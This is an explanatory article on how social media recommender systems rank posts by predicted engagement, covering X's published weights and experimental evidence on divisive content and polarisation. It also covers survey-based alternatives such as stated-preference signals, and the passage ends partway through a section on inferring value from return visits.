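# Recommender objectives beyond engagement: penalising divisive and manipulative content

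## How does a feed decide what to show, and what is it optimising?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large pool of items, the few that a particular person will see. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, it fills the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening the app. Most large platforms order the feed mainly by predicted engagement, with the posts the user is most likely to engage with at the top. Engagement means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or time spent watching.

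Critics of this arrangement worry about divisive content and manipulation. Divisive content expresses or provokes hostility between social or political groups; disagreement alone does not count. Manipulation is influence that serves the influencer's aim by exploiting a person's weaknesses or covertly changing what the person wants, and it can come from a post's author or from the recommender itself. Researchers and some platforms have proposed other aims for a feed, such as what users say they value, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and accurate learning. Most of these proposals change the formula that ranks posts.

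### From candidates to a feed

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article, describes four stages of algorithmic filtering, following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022). Moderation removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of posts to about 500 that might interest the user, and ranking scores each one. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order by comparing posts with one another, for example to spread out several posts by the same author.

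X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow these stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version the company released in 2025. Each time a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Filters drop posts the user has already seen or that are more than 48 hours old. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, and the system combines these estimates into a score. It then mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

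The code X released in August 2026 follows the same plan with a newer model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of that code, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts and makes about 60 predictions for each. Fifty posts remain after scoring, and 35 are shown; the other 15 replace any that later safety checks remove. A new ranking formula can therefore only reorder the posts that candidate generation has selected.

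### The ranking formula

A ranking function is the formula that gives each candidate post a score for a user and so sets its place in the feed. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between the two. The probabilities are forecasts, which later behaviour can prove right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. Making the model more accurate does not improve the weights.

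Two invented posts show what the weights do. Post A explains a housing bill. Post B attacks the other party's voters. Suppose that likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, and that the model makes these predictions for one user:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (explains a housing bill) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| B (attacks the other party's voters) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.46 |

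B comes first, although the user is more likely to like A. Its lead comes entirely from replies, and the formula ignores whether a reply would be friendly or hostile. If a reply counted one and a third times as much as a like, the posts would tie, and at any lower reply weight A would come first. The probabilities here are made up, and only studies of real feeds can establish whether hostile posts draw more of the actions that platforms reward.

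On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it was using, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists them. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply or a quotation 5, and copying the link to a post 20. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Replies count ten times as much as likes, as in the invented example. With X's weights, A would score 0.10 and B 0.23.

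Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Readers of the code divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

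The negative weights give an engagement formula some protection against unwanted posts. B leads A by 0.13 under X's numbers, but that lead would disappear if the user were 0.3 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on B than on A. This protection depends on people using the button often enough for the model to learn from it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users tend not to use such controls. The paper came out of a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms.

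Platforms adjust their weights often. In 2023 Twitter's published weight for a reply was 13.5, 27 times that of a like. The August 2026 weights have already changed too. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that after 24 November the weight was 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". He also describes a new label for posts that try to attract replies, which removes predicted replies from their score, but one switch is missing from the public code and he could not confirm that the rule was in use.

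### Quality terms and other rules

No large platform ranks by the sum alone. Cunningham and colleagues write that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that change with context. Many of the added terms are quality scores, which rate the post itself regardless of who sees it. Brown reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that adds terms for likes, comments, shares and viewing time, then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the post is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. A penalty on divisive posts could be subtracted in the same way.

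Other rules act on the finished score or alter a weight in special cases. On X, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. These rules can outweigh the content of a post. If the user and A's author followed each other and B came from a stranger, A would score 0.25 and B about 0.17, so the housing bill would come first.

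The form of the score matters as well as its weights. Because the terms are added together, a post with little of one reaction can make up for it with plenty of another, at a rate fixed by the weights. Li and Gao used a simulation to test how this affects misinformation, rebuilding Twitter's 2023 ranking and applying it to posts about the 2024 US election. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them widened the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites. A different rule did better than any of them. It scaled down a post's whole score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought. Their result concerns simulated users and unreliable sources, and it may not carry over to hostility. Post B ranks where it does because of replies, so a rule that requires replies would tend to help it against A.

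Platforms are now adding language models to these systems. X's 2025 code can use Grok, the company's own model, to label each post, and filters and the ranking model can use those labels. Bekavac and Mayer report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was merging such models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A model that reads the text of a post could supply better quality scores, including scores for hostility. It also makes the feed harder to inspect because the published code may not show how the model assigns its labels. For example, X's 2025 code contains the rule that removes posts labelled as spam, but not the definition of spam that Grok applies.

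### Four things that "optimise" can mean

An objective is whatever a ranking function, or the company tuning it, is set to increase or reduce. People who say that a platform "optimises for engagement" may mean quite different things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels. Understanding these levels requires two more terms. Retention is whether users keep coming back, measured for example by the number of daily active users. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on a different version of the feed to compare the effects.

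| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | A team's target over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | An experiment of one or two weeks that informs the decision to release a change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
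| Ranking weight | A term in the formula that scores each post | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company's ranking formula can maximise predicted engagement while its managers care about retention and revenue, and these goals can conflict. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. A launch test that measured only clicks would have made the change look like a failure.

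A company would ideally choose the weights that bring users back most over the long run, but nobody has a reliable way to find them. Finding them by experiment would take many large, long trials, so a platform can test only a few of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful but misleading, because people who reply a lot differ in many other ways from people who don't. Companies therefore rely partly on experience. Participants in the workshop broadly agreed that actions which take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, do more for retention than more casual ones. A heavy weight on replies fits that belief. It also means that B can be shown because the formula treats replies as a sign that users will keep coming back, whether or not replying to B would make this user more likely to return.

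### Why platforms rank this way

The main alternative is chronological order, with the newest posts first. Instagram and Twitter moved to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. Several companies have since kept some users on a roughly chronological feed to measure the difference, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In experiments in 2020, the chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In Twitter's long-running experiment, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

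The losses can take time to appear. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent was down by only 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The 3% and the 20% come from different feeds and years, so they are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that a launch test of a week or two can miss much of an effect.

Differences of this size give a business that sells advertising a strong reason to rank its feed, but they are weaker evidence that it should rank for engagement. The ordinary feeds in these experiments also used quality terms and other rules, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to predicted engagement. The experiments compared ranked feeds only with time order, and a feed ranked for another objective might hold people's attention just as well. They also measured effects only on the people reading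 the feed, not on those writing the posts.

Platforms can defend engagement as a guide to what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, accept that clicks, likes and shares often work well as a proxy, but warn that ranking by them can also encourage people to produce misleading, sensational or outrageous material. A stated preference is what a user says when asked whether they want to see an item. Revealed and stated preferences can differ for the same person and the same post. For example, someone may write a long reply to a post but, if surveyed, say that they would rather not have seen it.

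## Does ranking by engagement promote divisive content?

The argument that engagement ranking promotes divisive content combines three claims: that hostile posts attract more engagement than other posts, that ranking shows people more hostile posts than they would see from the accounts they chose to follow, and that reading these posts changes their political attitudes. Each claim needs its own evidence, because hostile posts could attract many replies without ranking increasing their reach, and a feed could fill with hostile posts without changing anyone's political attitudes.

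### Do hostile posts attract more engagement?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier observational studies in which emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other party received more engagement. Attempts to repeat those studies gave mixed results. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because an angry author may get many replies simply by having followers who like angry authors.

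Ranking by engagement may promote divisive content partly because people with more extreme views engage more. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site and paid people to use it. Participants chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, the site's version of a like or a share. They favoured articles near the top of the list and articles that matched their politics, and participants with more extreme views highlighted more often.

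The researchers then used these choices to rank the articles for the next visitor. A click added 1 point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight added 1 + η points, where η is the reward for active engagement. At the highest setting, η = 100, ten moderate readers who clicked on an article without highlighting it added 10 points in total, while one committed partisan who clicked on and highlighted another article added 101. Another setting, λ, controlled personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone saw the same list, and at λ = 1 left, centre and right readers each had a list that ignored the other groups' clicks.

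With both settings at their maximum, participants chose more extreme articles than with both at zero, and the choices of left and right readers moved further apart. Less extreme readers were clicking on articles that more extreme readers had pushed up the list. The experiment with people changed both settings at once, so only the accompanying simulations separate their effects. A reward of 100 is far larger than the ten-to-one ratio between replies and likes on X, and an article with an extreme political stance isn't necessarily hostile. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes a similar imbalance on social media, where engagement ranking makes a few provocative accounts look more typical than they are.

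### What does ranking add to users' own choices?

To measure how much divisive content ranking adds, researchers need a comparison that accounts for whom each user follows. On YouTube, for example, studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites, although critics had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each user's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, in random order.

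The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of a measure among posts in the chronological feed. The "in-group" is a person's own political side, and the "out-group" is the side they oppose.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Post leans strongly left or right | +0.24 |
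| Author expresses anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political posts | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the out-group after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of the in-group after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked feed was angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed, and users wanted its political posts less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer. These results count against the defence that engagement ranking just gives people what they would choose. That defence is stronger outside politics, since participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from participants' own ratings, it contained less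 hostility but had its own drawbacks.

Readers' judgements of anger and hostility could reflect their own politics, so Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the posts and found a similar pattern. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit covered only two weeks. The ranked feed also included posts from accounts users didn't follow, which the chronological feed left out, so the differences show the effect of Twitter's whole system, including how it selects candidate posts, and not of the ranking formula alone. But years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom these users followed, so the chronological feed may also have carried some of the hostility that ranking encourages.

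Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs than users who kept the ranked feed, which fits the Twitter result. On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. At least that autumn, Facebook's ranking promoted incivility while limiting some other content that critics worry about.

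Uncivil posts were also a small part of what people saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report that 3.15% of the posts their control group saw were classed as uncivil by Facebook's software, or about eight of the 267 posts an average participant saw in a day.

Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's ranking also separates left-wing from right-wing users. González-Bailón and colleagues analysed news links from the same election and concluded that ranking increased ideological segregation. A 2023 letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, responded that the data showed no overall increase from ranking in the period studied.

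On X, ranking showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts from both the ranked and the chronological feeds of several hundred US users in 2023. Activists' posts appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed, and news organisations' posts 58% less often. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more common. These figures do not measure hostility, because an activist's post can be civil.

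### How replies can teach a feed the wrong lesson

People often reply to posts because they object to them. If a platform treats those replies as a sign of interest, its system will learn to show them more such posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this pattern among 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026).

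Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They considered only followed accounts, so their result, unlike the comparison by Milli and colleagues, does not depend on posts from strangers.

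Epstein and colleagues compared the order in which people ranked the values with the order in which the feed promoted them. On their scale, 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values common among the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the feed's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

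The researchers also recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours. The next table shows how closely the values in the posts participants acted on matched their own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, while their replies had almost no relation to those values. Replies were only 6.8% of all actions, but the platform's published formulas weight them far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this produces a loop in which users argue with a post, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and ranks them higher, and users argue again.

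Post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters, shows how such a loop would work. With X's August 2026 weights, it scored 0.23 for a user the model estimated had a 4% chance of replying. If the user argues with a few similar posts and the model raises its estimate to 6%, B's score rises to 0.33, even though the user likes it no better than before.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The behavioural data covered 961 actions by 149 people, probably including about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues did not change anyone's feed, and they say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. A post that clashes with someone's values is also not necessarily hostile. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university where the team did much of the work, overstates the findings by reporting that users are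 more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite pattern.

An earlier audit also gives some reason to doubt that ranking mainly shows people what they oppose. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that, for far-left users, ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by about 22%. The audit classified the politics of authors, while Epstein and colleagues classified the values in individual posts. A feed can show users more posts from their political allies while still selecting the angriest ones.

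X did not respond to 404 Media's questions about the study (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied publicly. He confirmed that the system had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true". According to Bier, reply predictions had been the main reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. The company knew that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. Bier said that X had given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

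Bier had seen the internal data, and his account supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues propose. His claim about the remedy is harder to assess because ragebait has no standard definition. The weights X published that same month were still higher for replies than for likes. The change he meant may be the higher weight for replies between people who follow each other.

This change favours posts from friends but does not penalise hostility. If A, the explanation of a housing bill, and B both came from friends, A would score 0.25 and B 0.83, a much wider gap than before. The change can reduce hostility only to the extent that friends write fewer posts like B than strangers do.

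### Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues reported how they felt immediately after reading each post. Those reactions might fade within minutes. To detect a lasting effect, researchers need to assign people to different feeds for weeks and survey them afterwards.

Studies usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often measure this with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55.

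Guess and colleagues kept participants on chronological feeds for up to three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, yet their affective polarisation, disagreement on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Nyhan and colleagues tested a different change on 23,377 Facebook users in the same period. They kept the ranked feed but moved down content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of what people saw from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from politically mixed sources also rose.

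The researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They suggest that Facebook provides only a small part of most people's information and that opinions are hard to shift during a heated election. They also warn that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

This experiment was a weak test of divisive content. It penalised sources for agreeing with the user, whether or not they were hostile. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or by a little over one post a day. A third experiment in the series, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, examined reshared posts and also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

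Switching off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues could study both switching the feed on and switching it off, because about a quarter of their participants were already using X's chronological feed in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, paid them to stay on it and surveyed them at the end.

Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, by 0.14 SD, and some of their opinions moved to the right:

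- They gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (0.11 SD).
- They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08 SD).
- They became more sympathetic to the Kremlin's position on the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD).

Users who switched in the opposite direction showed no comparable change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarisation and party identification in one index, and neither switch altered it (estimated effects of −0.004 and 0.002 SD).

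The accounts people follow help to explain the asymmetry. Users new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one still followed the accounts they had found through ranking, so the switch changed what they read less than one might expect.

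Another possible explanation is that participants had chosen their original feed, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to ranking. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out differences in personality. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. They are evidence that a ranked feed can persuade people, in this case through what X promoted in 2023, but they do not show that ranking makes people dislike the other side more.

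Stronger interventions have sometimes changed polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation removes both the ranking and the followed accounts, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters. It does show that the platform as a whole could affect polarisation even if changing the feed's order has no measured effect.

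### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook changed its ranking during the 2020 experiments, so the control group did not see its ordinary feed. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and some of these measures reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

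Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of that difference.

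If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, then without them Facebook's normal feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the 41% difference found with them. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall covered only about the second half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have made their estimate of the fall too high.

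Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a repost of a press report from September 2024, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. The company and its research partners also said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, decided that no correction was needed but wanted readers to know of the concerns.

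The dispute limits what can be concluded from the null result on polarisation. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made more cautious than usual, and an ordinary engagement feed might have done worse in that comparison. The objection is weaker against Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups used Facebook's ranked feed and the measures would have affected both. But their experiment still took place under unusual conditions, so its results may not apply to Facebook in normal times.

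### Why a chronological feed is a poor test of a new objective

A chronological feed gives no weight to hostility, accuracy or what users value. If post B is published five minutes after post A, B comes first. An account that posts ten times a day also takes up ten times as much of the feed as one that posts once. Someone who wants to see fewer attacks on the other party's voters has no reason to expect a chronological feed to show fewer.

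Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility and increased untrustworthy content, which could push attitudes in opposite directions. People also use the platform less after the switch, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new order from the effect of spending less time on it.

Engagement ranking still influences the posts, because users still follow accounts they found through the old feed and authors continue to write for the audience that remains on it.

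Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for good?*, reach a similar judgement using a theoretical model. In it, a platform that maximises engagement shows users too much from people like themselves, so users learn less from one another. The authors find that a chronological feed, which they say the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer, is not a good enough remedy, and they design a different algorithm to break up echo chambers.

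Guess and colleagues therefore compared one imperfect feed with another, so their results don't show what a feed designed to reduce hostility would do. A more direct test keeps the ranked feed and changes only the position of hostile posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on X, where moving posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down changed affective polarisation.

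## Can a feed serve what users say they want?

People sometimes act as though they want a post and then say that they don't. Meta noticed that some Facebook users like a post and then press the Show Less button. In a 2018 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg said that as posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, people engage with them more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A feed that relies on behaviour will keep serving such posts. To serve stated preferences instead, a platform has to ask users what they want, or find a signal that stands in for their answers, and then decide how much to trust that information.

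### Why behaviour can mislead a well-meaning platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. Like a host who sees only how much the guest eats, a platform sees only how much its users scroll.

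Their model treats a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and takes the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, so each post costs W.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
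- p is the probability that a post catches the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next post. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The average session then has two parts, the posts the reflective self wanted and the overrun:

Posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

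Suppose v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self wants five posts on average and gains 0.6 from each, or 3 in total. The platform now makes its posts more moreish without improving them.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts wanted | Overrun | Posts seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | User stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

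Engagement rises by 60%, from five posts to eight, while welfare falls from 3 to 0. A further increase in moreishness would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit from the visit.

The platform cannot detect the problem from session length. A seven-post session in the table gives the user a welfare of 1. If the platform had kept p at 0 and made its posts interesting for longer, by raising q to 6/7, the user would also have seen seven posts but had a welfare of 4.2. The two changes would look equally successful in an experiment that counted posts.

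The platform in the model isn't greedy. It tries to make users happy but fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they prefer. An independent browser extension that reranked the feed by the user's activity would make the same mistake. Engagement isn't always a bad guide in the model, however. In another example, posts become more valuable as they become more moreish, and welfare rises with engagement up to a point, then falls.

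The model is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It assumes that people know roughly how much a visit is worth to them, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person later enjoys. It also doesn't treat hostile content differently from other content. It counts Post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters, as a loss if the post holds a user who can't resist arguing, and as a gain if the user's reflective self is glad to read it.

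### Asking about single posts

A platform can get a better idea of what users want on reflection by asking them. It shows a small random sample of users a short question about one post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model on the replies to predict how any user would answer about any post, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Cunningham and colleagues reported on a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

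Surveying a random sample of users has the advantage of including people who read without reacting. A small share of users produces most of the likes and replies on a platform, so a formula trained on engagement learns mainly from them.

With X's August 2026 weights, invented post A (the explanation of a housing bill) scored 0.10 and invented post B scored 0.23. Suppose a model predicts that this user would say yes to seeing posts like A with probability 0.7 and posts like B with probability 0.5. If the platform adds that prediction to the score with a weight of 1, A scores 0.80 and B 0.73, so A comes first. Any weight above 0.65 also puts A first. If the two predicted probabilities were equal, no weight would change the order.

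One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. That is far too little to tell what one person thinks of one post, but the predictions may still improve a feed on average over thousands of posts. Several platforms said the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, and gave cats and politics as an example. A platform that wanted to use surveys to limit divisive posts would therefore need to check its predictions on political content separately.

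Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a more recent account of such a system. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no and train a small model on the results. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of behaviour such as likes and watch time, so it can learn from a small number of answers.

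| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos it marked as a match that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The earlier rule inferred people's interests from their behaviour, and more than half of the videos it chose as matches did not match those interests. Facebook now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted survey answer and moves down those with a low one. It also uses the predictions when it gathers candidate videos, so the survey affects which videos are considered as well as their order.

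In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2% and retention improved, which suggests that a platform can listen to its users without losing them. The results reveal less about hostility, because posts that broke Facebook's rules fell by only 0.34%, and a committed partisan could truthfully answer that an attack on the other party matches their interests very well.

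Another team at Meta chose a question closer to the company's own goal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions, about whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time. They reweighted the answers by age, region and activity because some kinds of user answer surveys more readily than others.

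Users' answers to the question about returning predicted whether they came back the next day better than engagement or their answers to the other two questions did, especially for users with little history on the platform. When the team added predicted answers to the ranking, engagement, retention and content quality rose in a 14-day experiment. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey predictions help retention, although several platforms had told them that they do. Meta's two accounts now provide some such evidence, though Meta runs the system they describe.

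The three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "match your interests". The intention to return was more closely related to "worth your time" for videos about learning or do-it-yourself, and to "match your interests" for videos about celebrities or fashion. A platform that picks one question therefore also favours some kinds of content over others.

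Small changes in wording also matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants often got quite different results when they asked users whether a post angers them than when they asked whether it would anger others. Several struggled to get any answers below 4 on a five-point scale, since "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

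### Inferring value from return visits

Surveys interrupt people, and most users never see one. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to infer what people want on reflection from when they come back, rather than from what they do during a visit. They assume that impulsive scrolling may bring someone back within hours but that this effect soon fades, while the effect of a worthwhile visit lasts longer.

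They write the rate at which a user arrives at time t as a base rate plus a contribution from every earlier visit:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂d)]

Here μ is the base rate and d is the time since each earlier visit. The α₁ term is the impulsive pull and the α₂ term is the pull of value. Each α depends on what the user saw during that visit, and each β sets how quickly the pull fades. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂. In the main simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so one unit of time after a visit, the impulsive pull had fallen to about 2% of its initial strength and the pull of value to about 37%.

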